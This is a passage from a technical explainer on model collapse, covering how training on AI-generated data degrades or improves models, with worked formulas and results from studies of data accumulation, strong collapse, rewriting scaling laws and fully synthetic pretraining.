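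In their loop, the first model learns from real examples. It then supplies the answers for a new set of inputs, with some random noise added, and the next model learns only from those answers. After k rounds, a final model trains on the latest synthetic data, and the researchers test it against the true weights. If every model has more examples than weights to estimate,

test error ≈ σ² × φ/(1 − φ) + k × σ₀² × φ₀/(1 − φ₀)

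The symbols have the following meanings:

- φ = d/T, where d is the number of weights and T is the number of examples the final model trains on.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in those examples.
- φ₀ = d/T₀, where T₀ is the number of examples each earlier model trained on.
- σ₀² is the variance of the noise in the earlier examples.
- k is the number of synthetic generations, so k = 0 means that the final model trains on real data.

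The fraction φ/(1 − φ) measures how hard it is to estimate the weights from the available examples. It is 0.11 with ten examples per weight and 1 with two, and it rises steeply as the number of examples falls toward the number of weights.

The first part of the formula is the ordinary error of a model trained on real data. The second part is the error added by training on earlier models' output, and it grows in proportion to k. Each generation adds the same amount of error because it estimates the weights from a new noisy sample, and that error carries over to the next generation.

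In one case that Dohmatob and colleagues tested, each model has 300 weights and each earlier model trains on 600 examples. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the earlier examples and 0.1 in the final ones. With 1,000 final examples, a model trained on real data has an error of about 0.004. One synthetic generation raises this to 0.044, and ten raise it to 0.404. Increasing the final training set to 10,000 examples would only lower the error after ten generations to 0.400, because more data helps the final model copy its predecessor more accurately but doesn't correct the errors in the predecessor's weights.

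The model in this example eventually becomes useless. After about 25 generations, it has a larger error than a model that always answers zero, assuming the inputs and true weights are scaled so that always answering zero gives an error of 1.

Models can degrade even without noise if the earlier models have too few examples. For instance, 150 examples can't determine all 300 weights of a model, and the standard method sets whatever they can't determine to zero. If every generation receives different inputs, each one loses half of the remaining signal, measured by the sum of the squared weights. After five generations, only 3% is left. The predictions shrink towards zero, whereas noise makes them drift away from the truth.

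Several companies' models may learn from one another's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) extends the regression analysis to such networks. If the models perform about equally well when trained on natural data, whether a given model collapses depends only on which models it learns from, directly or indirectly. A model that learns from a much weaker one can collapse regardless of the rest of the network.

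### How fast would the data have to grow?

The regression result assumes that every generation trains on the same amount of data. Since larger samples contain less random error, developers could try to offset the accumulated error by generating more data each time. Xu and colleagues worked out how much more they would need. In their example of estimating a mean, the expected squared error is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + …

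where n is the number of real samples and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the later synthetic samples. If all the samples are the same size, the sum grows steadily without limit. If the synthetic samples grow in proportion to the number of generations (n, 2n, 3n), the sum still has no limit, though it grows very slowly. Dohmatob and colleagues found the same logarithmic growth in regression. To keep the error bounded for ever, the sample size has to grow faster than that.

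If the synthetic sample size grows with the square of the generation number (n, 4n, 9n, where n is the size of the original sample), the squared error never exceeds about 2.6 times that of the first model. If the sample size doubles every time, starting at 2n, the limit is twice the first model's squared error. Doubling requires much more data, because the tenth synthetic sample is 1,024 times as large as the original, compared with 100 times under the square rule. When the estimates are substantially biased, the samples have to grow faster still, because bias pushes every step of the random walk in the same direction.

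The extra data only preserves what the first model learned. The term 1/n, the error from the limited supply of real data, stays in the sum however much text the later models generate. A later model may by chance be closer to the truth than the first, and Xu and colleagues calculate the probability of this. But a developer without real data to test against can't tell when it has happened.

### From new images to copies

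Image quality and diversity can deteriorate within a few generations, although the bell curve suggests that variety should shrink slowly when training sets are large. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for diffusion models in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*. They found that successive models shift from producing new images (generalisation) to copying images from their training data (memorisation).

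Shi and colleagues trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They started with between 1,024 and 32,768 real images, and each later model learned only from its predecessor's output. They measured originality as the average distance between each generated image and the most similar image in the training set. This distance fell almost exponentially over the generations, and faster when the starting set was smaller. Models that started with 1,024 images copied from the beginning, while those that started with 32,768 produced new images at first but could only copy after several generations.

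The size of the training set stayed the same, so a shortage of images can't explain the change. Shi and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, meaning the images became more predictable as a group. The generated images formed many tight clusters, although their overall range stayed fairly stable. A model can memorise such a set more easily than a varied one, and its output then forms even tighter clusters. Variance mostly measures the overall range, so it can miss this kind of collapse.

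Across all the starting sizes and generations, the entropy of the training set correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the originality score. This figure probably overstates the evidence, because the researchers calculated both from distances between neighbouring images. Both tend to fall when images crowd together, even if neither causes the other. Their test of a remedy is more persuasive. When they chose more varied subsets of the available images for training, the shift towards copying slowed and the generated images were better and more diverse.

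## Does model collapse happen under realistic conditions?

The training loops that degrade fastest discard the original data after the first generation. On the web, old pages mostly stay online as new ones, some of them AI-written, are added. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this difference matters. They ran each loop twice, once replacing the previous training set with each generation's output and once adding that output to all the data collected so far, including the originals.

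### Replacing data or accumulating it

For text, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each round, the newest model generated a dataset of the same size, and they trained a new model on either that dataset alone or that dataset plus all the earlier ones. The table gives the loss on held-out stories, calculated with natural logarithms.

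| Model | First generation | Fourth, accumulated | Fourth, replaced | Tenth, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, low temperature | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not given |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not given |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, and 2.91 to about 18. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens, so lowering it directly cuts off the tails of the distribution. Replacing the data with low-temperature output for ten generations raised the perplexity to about 19,000, close to guessing. When data accumulated instead, the same setting did no visible harm by the fourth generation.

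Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers ran a version of replacement in which the synthetic dataset grew as fast as the accumulated one. The small GPT-2's loss still rose, to 2.18 by the fourth generation, so the benefit of accumulation came at least partly from keeping the original stories.

The slight improvement under accumulation is weaker evidence that the models learned anything from the synthetic stories, because each model made one pass through a larger dataset and so also trained for longer. TinyStories is also an easy test for collapse. Even its "real" stories are synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and simple stories contain few rare words or facts that a model could lose.

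The second experiment used a diffusion model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Over eight generations, its loss stayed roughly constant when data accumulated. When data were replaced, its loss rose mostly in the first synthetic generation and changed little afterwards.

Accumulating data worked less well for images of faces. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used autoencoders, which learn to compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it, and which can generate new faces by decoding random codes. With replacement, the models ended up generating essentially a single face. Accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The error still rose slowly with each generation, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces, although major features such as gender still varied. The later models could still represent these details, since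 they could reconstruct glasses and hats from photographs that contained them. But they hardly ever generated them, and in a loop only the generated images reach the next model.

### Why accumulated errors stay bounded

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with the linear regression loop from the previous section. In their version, every generation uses the same inputs, and the latest model supplies a new set of noisy answers. If the data accumulate, the weights of the nth model are

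estimated weights = true weights + A × (E₁ + E₂/2 + E₃/3 + … + Eₙ/n)

Here Eᵢ is the noise in the ith set of answers, and A is a matrix that turns noise in the answers into errors in the weights. E₁, the noise in the real answers, affects the weights in full because the first model learns it and every later set of answers reproduces it. The second set is half of the training data when it is added, so its noise moves the weights half as far as it would alone, and the tenth set's noise moves them a tenth as far.

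Test error depends on the square of these effects, so the contributions shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. In units of the first model's error, the results are:

| What happens to the data | Sum of contributions | After ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sets of equal size replace them | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 10 | No limit |
| Ever larger synthetic sets replace them | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … | about 2.9 | No limit, but very slow growth |
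| They accumulate | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … | about 1.55 | Never above π²/6, or about 1.64 |

However, a bounded error is a modest achievement. The tenth model trains on ten times as many examples as the first. If all of those examples had been real and had far outnumbered the model's weights, its error would have been about 0.1 instead of 1.55. The nine synthetic sets took extra computation and made the model slightly worse. Accumulation preserves most of what the first model learned from real data, but it can't add to that knowledge in this setting.

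The guarantee also depends on the kind of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that, for maximum likelihood estimation under standard statistical assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero. But they constructed cases outside those assumptions in which models collapse arbitrarily fast, even with the original data still in the training set. It isn't obvious that large neural networks satisfy the assumptions.

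### When more data stops helping

Developers collect more data because they expect a better model, so an error that merely stays bounded would disappoint them. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, asked what happens if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic while the whole dataset grows. For a simple linear regression with many more examples than weights,

test error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²

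where d is the number of weights, n the number of examples, σ² the variance of the noise and p the synthetic share. The last symbol, c², measures how far the synthetic answers differ on average from the true ones. The first term is the ordinary error, which shrinks as n grows. The second doesn't contain n at all, so it sets a floor that no amount of data can lower.

The floor exists because the regression cannot distinguish wrong examples from correct ones. The fitted weights therefore fall between the true weights and the weights behind the synthetic answers. With 10% synthetic data, they lie 10% of the way from the true weights to the wrong ones, so their squared distance from the true weights is 1% of c².

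Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues would call very low-quality synthetic data. If 10% of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.01. At 100 examples per weight, the total error is 0.02, half of it from the floor. Ten times as much data lowers the total only to 0.011. With purely real data, it would lower the error from 0.01 to 0.001. If only 1% of the data is synthetic, the floor is 0.0001 and equals the ordinary error only at 10,000 examples per weight. So even 1% synthetic data eventually stops progress, but a developer would need an enormous dataset to notice.

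Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. As the amount of data grows, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero, which effectively means discarding them.

Dohmatob and colleagues found the same pattern in small neural networks that classify handwritten digits. They also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on children's stories, mixing in stories that another GPT-2 had written. Even moderate shares of synthetic text made the model improve more slowly as the researchers added data. They expected the loss to eventually level off or improve only very slowly, but it did not reach a plateau in the language experiment.

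Larger models did not reliably help. When the researchers trained GPT-2 models of different depths on synthetic stories alone, the deeper models did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion. This is a concern because the industry keeps increasing both model size and the amount of data.

The theory's weak point as a forecast is that it assumes c² stays fixed. Newer models may write more like people, and developers can filter out the worst synthetic text, both of which would lower c². The paper also counts any data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. By this definition, outdated or careless human writing, which has always been common in web crawls, would also cause strong collapse.

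In practice, whether AI text harms a model seems to depend on the kind of text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes large experiments with a single round of synthetic data. Mixing rephrased web pages with natural text did not make models worse, but mixing in textbook-style text written by a model often did, even when most of the mixture was natural.

The results on accumulation and on strong collapse are compatible, although the papers' titles suggest otherwise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study whether the error stays finite, while Dohmatob and colleagues study whether more data keeps reducing it. In the regression loop with accumulated data, the error stays finite, but more data doesn't reduce it.

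### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the dispute is about what the word means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers and found eight definitions, which several papers mixed without notice. Three concern the loss on real data:

- The loss rises catastrophically.
- The loss rises at all.
- The loss grows without limit over the generations.

Four concern the output:

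- Its variety shrinks towards zero.
- Distinct groups in the real data merge or disappear.
- The tails disappear.
- The models produce things that never occur in the real data.

Under the remaining definition, a model collapses when extra data improves it less than the usual relationship between data and loss predicts. Strong model collapse fits this definition.

Whether the StyleGAN2 faces from the previous section show collapse depends on the definition. When Alemohammad's team kept the original photographs and added synthetic ones, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team counted any lasting deterioration as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only deterioration that grows without limit, so they cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

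Definitions can also shift within one paper. In a 2023 preprint, Shumailov's team defined early and late collapse by changes in the output, but then proved that in a loop of bell curves, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues split that distance into two parts and found that all of the unlimited growth comes from drift in the mean. The variance shrinks to zero, but its contribution to the distance is limited. In the 2023 preprint, the language models' perplexity settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this is collapse only in the sense that later models produced text the original would never have produced.

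Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation experiments, so the paper isn't a neutral assessment. Still, it sensibly proposes giving more weight to studies that resemble how developers actually pretrain models. Developers use more computation and more data for each new model (Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions), and they don't delete their human text. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic forecasts depend on implausible conditions, but they take the threat to the tails seriously, and the vanishing glasses suggest that this concern is justified.

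### What if the training budget is fixed?

Accumulating data takes more compute with each generation, because the tenth model has to process ten times as much data as the first. To limit this, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let data accumulate but trained each model on a random subset of fixed size. They tested this on bell curves, on another statistical method for estimating distributions and on fine-tuned language models. The loss worsened slowly, whereas replacing all the data each time caused outright collapse.

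When each model estimates the mean of a bell curve, the squared error after ten generations of full accumulation is 1.55 times the first model's, as in regression. With random subsets of the original size, it is about 2.7 times, and it never exceeds 3. Subsets add error because each model sees only part of the pool, and the samples it generates then carry that extra error back into the pool. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of each subset is real data, but the error is still far below the tenfold increase under replacement.

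### A single outside data point

In 2026, researchers announced that a single piece of real data could be enough to prevent model collapse. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) had made the argument in a preprint, *Lost in Retraining*, and *Physical Review Letters* published the final version. The argument covers exponential families, a class of distributions in which the logarithm of each outcome's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, plus a constant. The class includes coin flips, Poisson counts and simple models of magnets. Large language models fall outside it, and Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that such networks work in a very different regime.

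For example, if you estimate a coin's chance of heads from M flips, simulate M new flips with that estimate, and keep repeating the process, a sample will eventually be all heads or all tails. After that, the estimate can't change. Adding one flip of the real coin to every round keeps the loop from getting stuck, because a real tail will eventually turn up among the simulated heads.

Surprisingly, this works however large M is. One real flip among a million barely shifts the estimate, but with a million simulated flips the random drift from round to round is also tiny. Both effects shrink at the same rate as M grows, so increasing M doesn't make either one dominate.

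Escaping collapse is not the same as staying accurate, though. Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model's parameters take each value in the long run. The probability is proportional to

e^(−2m × D(q‖p))

where m is the number of outside points in each round and D is the divergence of the model p from the real distribution q. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, the formula makes every estimate from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. The model hasn't collapsed, but it is useless as a guide to the coin. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate typically lies within about 3.5 percentage points of the truth.

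Rare outcomes fare worse. If an outcome has a true probability of 1% and each round includes one real observation, the model will give that outcome less than a tenth of its true probability nearly 90% of the time.

The collapse and the recovery are also slow. Both take a number of generations comparable to M, so with a million samples neither would be noticeable after ten generations.

In the preprint, whether one outside data point prevents collapse depends on the model and on the outside data. King's College London's publicity, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), goes further, saying that one point prevents collapse "in all cases". The published version adds evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and the team hopes to test larger networks next. For developers, the work shows that a steady supply of real data changes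 the long-run behaviour of a loop. How much real data they need is a separate question, but it is certainly more than one point.

### Training on what the model finds surprising

Another response is to change the training method. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ForTIFAI*, note that a model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to other text. Their loss function therefore ignores any token the model already gives a probability above 90%, so training concentrates on less predictable tokens. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that *npj Artificial Intelligence* later published the study.

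Shabgahi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters in six stages. Each stage added a portion of new human text, while the latest model regenerated all the earlier text. The human share of the text fell from 100% to about one-sixth. This setup is more realistic than full replacement because new human text keeps arriving, but it is harsher than the web, where AI copies don't replace old human pages.

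On Wikipedia text, the Llama model trained with the ordinary loss fell from 58.5% to 45.7% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. With the new loss, it fell from 61.8% to 48.4%. It started and finished higher, but the decline was no smaller. Some of the decline may come from repeated fine-tuning on a narrow set of articles, which can erode a model's other abilities whether a person or a model wrote the text.

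The method looked stronger in a test of whether models remembered facts from the first portion of text. Accuracy fell to 75% between the first and second rounds of regeneration with the ordinary loss, but took three rounds to fall that far with the new one. Shabgahi and colleagues describe this as a 2.3-fold improvement, though their conclusion gives 1.7. The experiment measured how many rounds the models lasted, although Parker reports that they tolerated a proportion of synthetic data 2.3 times as high.

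Gezici and Giannotti (2026), in *Learning by Surprise*, apply a similar principle to whole documents. They fine-tune on the documents the model predicts least well, and report results comparable to, and sometimes better than, those from human data. Neither method requires developers to know which text is AI-written, which is an advantage when using text from the web.

### Evidence from the web

Laboratory experiments that repeatedly train models on AI output leave out much of what happens to online text. People edit AI drafts, websites delete pages, and developers filter what they collect. A more direct test is to train the same kind of model on web crawls from different years.

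While building FineWeb, a large public dataset drawn from Common Crawl, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) at the company Hugging Face trained small models on individual Common Crawl snapshots and compared their benchmark scores. They also counted expressions that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These expressions became much more common in snapshots taken after ChatGPT's release, but models trained on those snapshots did not score worse. The researchers concluded only that AI text did not seem to cause drastic harm.

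That caution was right, because newer crawls differ from older ones in many ways besides AI text, including which sites they cover and how often benchmark questions appear on them. The comparison also ended in 2024, when AI-written pages were rarer than they are now, and it covered only one round of training.

A simple calculation suggests that the harm would be hard to detect at current levels of AI-written text. Suppose each generation of a model estimates the mean of a bell curve from a dataset of fixed size, where a share p of the data comes from the previous model and the rest is new human data. The squared error eventually settles at 1/(1 − p²) times that of a model trained on human data alone. If p is 10%, the share of AI-written pages in Pew's July 2026 crawl, the error is 1% larger. At 50% it is 33% larger, and at 90% it is more than five times as large.

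Systematic flaws accumulate faster. If every model adds the same small bias, the total settles at 1/(1 − p) times that bias, where p is the AI-generated share of the training data. That is 1.11 times the bias at 10%, twice at 50% and ten times at 90%. Real models are far more complicated, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the safe share of synthetic data depends on the task. But the arithmetic suggests that contamination becomes dangerous when human text is a small part of the mixture, and that a crawl with 10% AI text is far from that point.

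Even a model trained only on AI text can remain stable if the model that wrote the text drew only on stable sources, as in one example from *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*.

Frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was trained partly on synthetic data, have kept improving as AI-generated text has spread across the web. This rules out the popular prediction that a few generations of training on a contaminated web would make models useless.

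It doesn't rule out a smaller harm. Over the same years, developers increased computing power, improved their filters and expanded reinforcement learning, and any of these gains could hide harm from contamination. Average scores may also miss it. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that variety and coverage of rare cases can shrink while loss and accuracy look stable or even improve. A model could get better at mathematics and programming every year while losing knowledge of minority dialects or local history. To find out, a developer would have to train two frontier models that differ only in whether their web data includes AI-written pages, and test both on rare material.

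## How can AI-written data improve a model?

A developer who generates trillions of tokens wants to improve the model as well as avoid collapse. A theorem from information theory seems to rule out any improvement.

### The objection from information theory

According to the data processing inequality, processing a dataset cannot add information about the world it came from. For example, if a weather diary has no entry for 3 March, no summary, translation or quiz made from it will show the temperature that day. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this principle to model training.

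Let X be whatever the model should learn about, D the training data and Z the trained model. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If training uses only D and random numbers, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

The proof adds up the information that D and Z jointly carry about X in two different orders:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z given D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D given Z)

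Someone who already has D learns nothing more about X from Z, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X;Z) can't exceed I(X;D).

In a self-consuming loop with no outside data, the models' information about X therefore can't increase. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to judge whether answers met a user's requirements, which it had to infer from the conversation. Each new version learned from the previous version's verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the model accepted fewer of them every round until it rejected nearly all of them.

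The theorem is correct, so synthetic data can only help in ways the theorem doesn't cover. It doesn't address how hard information is to extract from the data, and it applies only when no new information comes from outside. But a teacher model may have learned from data the student never sees, and a verifier can supply new information in every round.

### Information that takes work to extract

Mutual information counts a fact as available if any computation, however long, could recover it from the data. Real models have limited parameters and see most documents only a few times. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit in a short program and in principle determine the best move in every position, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned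 almost nothing. Yet it plays better than any person, and its parameters hold megabytes of strategy.

Finzi and colleagues propose measuring epiplexity, the structure that a learner with a given amount of compute can extract from data. A rough estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. The area is large if the loss keeps falling for a long time, and small if the model learns everything at once or learns nothing.

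One experiment tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of cells changes step by step and each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. Language models saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. With one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result. With another, the result looked random and the loss hardly fell. A third rule produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the loss kept falling as training went on. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation alone can produce data worth learning from, but it can also produce noise. Epiplexity, which measures how much structure a model can learn from data, doesn't show whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

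Rewritten web pages may help in a similar way. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B rephrase each page up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Adding the rephrased pages lowered the loss on held-out, unrephrased web text from 3.55 to 3.41. The researchers estimate that a model trained only on real text would need 1.48 times as much of it to do equally well.

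The arrangement of the text also mattered. The estimate rose to 1.64 when Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a page into one long document, and to 1.80 when they instead inserted generated explanations between the parts of the original page. In the joined documents, placing the original after its rephrased versions worked slightly better than placing it before. This order adds no facts, but it requires the model to predict a detailed page from less detailed summaries. The researchers suspect that the model learns more from this harder task.

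However, Llama 3.1 8B has about 27 times as many parameters as the student and was trained on far more text, so some of the gain may come from information it picked up in that training. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work with a generator trained on the same data as the student, but testing this would have cost too much. The source of the gain matters because a laboratory with the most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher. Teachers can also pass on unwanted traits.

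### A scaling law for rewriting

Roberts and colleagues asked how much of a training set should consist of rewritten text once the developer also has to pay for the rewriting. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a large model's loss from the results of smaller ones:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, R the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and T the amount of distinct natural text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. F is a penalty for repeating natural text, and it is zero if the text lasts for the whole training run. E(R) is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data:

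E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

One reading of this formula is that the test text contains some material more common in natural documents and some more common in rewrites. As R rises, the first kind becomes scarcer in training, which increases the first logarithmic term, and the second kind becomes more common, which reduces the other term. The constants ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well each type of text covers the other's material, and λₙ and λₛ measure how much each kind of material matters. E(R) is often lowest when the training data mixes natural documents and rewrites.

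The compute budget covers both training and rewriting:

total operations = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

where Nᵣ is the size of the rewriter. If a rewriter with 1.7 billion parameters writes 32% of the training set, rewriting costs about twice as much as training for a model with 170 million parameters. For a model with 22 billion, it adds less than 2%. In the fitted law, this cost is the only thing that holds down the best share of rewrites in small runs, because E(R) doesn't depend on the model's size.

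Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The estimated best share of rewrites for general text was under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². To check the forecast, they trained four 22-billion-parameter models on 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewrites. The 32% model did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction. They didn't test closer shares such as 20% or 40%, which might have done better.

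The best share of rewrites depends on the subject. For general text it levels off at 32%, and for question answering at 77%. For mathematics and code it reaches 100%, and training on rewrites alone roughly halved the loss on code, from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. The rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, had learned from specialised collections of mathematics and code that were better than the educational web pages in the student's natural data. The student therefore learned indirectly from those collections, gaining knowledge that its natural data lacked.

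### Can a student beat its rewriter?

The model with 32% rewrites predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, despite using only about a tenth as much training compute. The table gives some of the results in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Text source | Student, natural text only | Student, 32% rewrites | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| English web pages (C4) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
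| Twitter posts | 2.591 | 2.453 | 2.455 |
| Reddit | 1.089 | 1.022 | 1.001 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

On average, the rewriter was still slightly ahead. The student had about 13 times as many parameters, which helps explain how it could overtake a model trained on 11 trillion tokens. On six of the ten sources where it won, the student trained only on natural text also beat the rewriter. On the other four, the student beat the rewriter only when its training data included rewrites, and by at most 0.008 bits per byte. The experiment shows that a rewriter's ability doesn't limit how good its students can be, but in most of these cases the student's size and natural data would have been enough to beat the rewriter.

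In their other experiment, Roberts and colleagues removed most of the teacher's advantage by having a model rewrite its own 5 billion tokens of training text for a student of the same size. A developer with so little text would otherwise have to repeat it, and models trained on repeated text began to overfit after about three passes, so their predictions of new text got worse. Mixing in rewrites delayed the overfitting. For the model with 3 billion parameters, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with enough compute for three passes to 71% with enough for 24.

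The gain depended on the task and the source text. On mathematics and code, the best mixture did better than natural text alone at every budget, but on question answering, natural text alone was better up to a budget of six passes. Rewrites also helped less when the researchers started from DCLM, another collection of web text.

A little outside information did enter this loop. To get usable rewrites, the researchers first fine-tuned the rewriter on 1,000 documents rewritten by a much stronger model, GLM-5.2. Those documents contained 7 million tokens, or 0.14% of the natural collection's size. They could hardly have supplied many facts, but they may have taught the rewriter how to lay out a good explanation. With that reservation, the result supports the first reply to the objection, that a single model doesn't extract everything from its training text and a restatement gives the next model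 another chance to learn what the first one missed.

### Which kind of synthetic text helps?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compared two kinds of synthetic text by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The first kind was web pages that a model had rephrased as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. The second was "textbook" chapters that a model wrote from keywords or outlines, so most of the facts came from the model.

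Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on unfiltered Common Crawl. But with large datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds Common Crawl reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on Common Crawl alone. The best share of text rephrased in an encyclopedic style was consistently around 30%. Training on AI-written textbooks alone was notably worse than training on web text, and for small models and datasets the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

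The 30% figure is close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues found for general text, although only they counted the rewriting towards the budget. This difference matters little at their largest budget, where rewriting took up almost none of the total. The agreement doesn't extend to mathematics and code. The five- to tenfold speed-up is much larger than the gain of 1.48 that Kim's team found, but that team started from a filtered web collection and compared the results with a carefully tuned model trained repeatedly on the same text. Rephrasing an unfiltered crawl also cleans up bad pages, and an ordinary filter could do some of that.

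Using a larger model to rewrite training text does not always produce better data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that text from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked better than text from a 3-billion one. Text from a 70-billion model worked no better than the 8-billion model's, and its encyclopedic rephrasing was consistently worse. This suggests that rewrites of general text don't help mainly by passing on the rewriting model's knowledge, since the largest model should then have produced the best ones.

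Vocabulary partly explains why mixtures do better. Every training set lacked some words that appeared in the tests, and those words raised the loss. Rephrased text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than Common Crawl. Common Crawl had the widest vocabulary and most resembled the test text, yet it did worse than the mixtures, so clarity or structure must matter too.

Mixtures with rephrased text were also projected to reach a lower final loss than Common Crawl alone. This is evidence against the prediction that any share of synthetic data eventually stops progress, at least for a single round of training and at these sizes.

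### Models that never see a web page

*It's All Training* (2026) describes an experiment in which the French company PleIAs and its partners trained models only on synthetic text. Their dataset, SYNTH, starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, most of them from a list of essential topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The source text has about 80 million tokens, and the finished dataset has nearly 80 billion.

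To produce the data, the researchers fine-tuned two helper models on examples from a leading language model. The first helper wrote varied questions about each passage. The second received a question, its source passage and a related passage, and wrote an answer with a short record of the reasoning. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers will learn to answer everything. The researchers also added tasks such as arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

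Researchers trained a model with 600 million parameters on 158 billion tokens of this text. It scored 4.7 percentage points below the similar-sized Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below on open-ended ones, but Qwen3 had been trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The researchers also trained two more models of the same design, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents, and then gave each a brief round of instruction training. The SYNTH model scored 11 to 17 points higher than both.

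That comparison favours SYNTH somewhat, because the dataset includes multiple-choice questions and instructions from the start of training. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, the other two models did no better than chance, which suggests they had barely learned the format. The experiment shows that synthetic text can teach a small model to use knowledge efficiently, but it is weaker evidence that synthetic text conveys more knowledge.

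SYNTH models fell well behind on tests where broad web knowledge helps, such as the science exam ARC-Challenge. On subjects from its source articles, the largest SYNTH model got 82% of its checkable claims right and declined to answer 20% of the time. On Wikipedia subjects outside those articles, it got 62% right and declined 67% of the time. A comparable model trained on web text got 81% right on these outside subjects and declined only 7% of the time. Expanding the source articles a thousandfold made their contents much easier to learn, but *It's All Training* acknowledges that the choice of articles puts a "hard ceiling" on what the models can know.

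### Generate, check, keep, train

A verifier can add information that neither the training text nor the model contains. A model attempts each problem many times, a program checks every attempt, and the model then trains on the successful ones, as in the development of DeepSeek's R1. Developers can repeat the cycle with the improved model.

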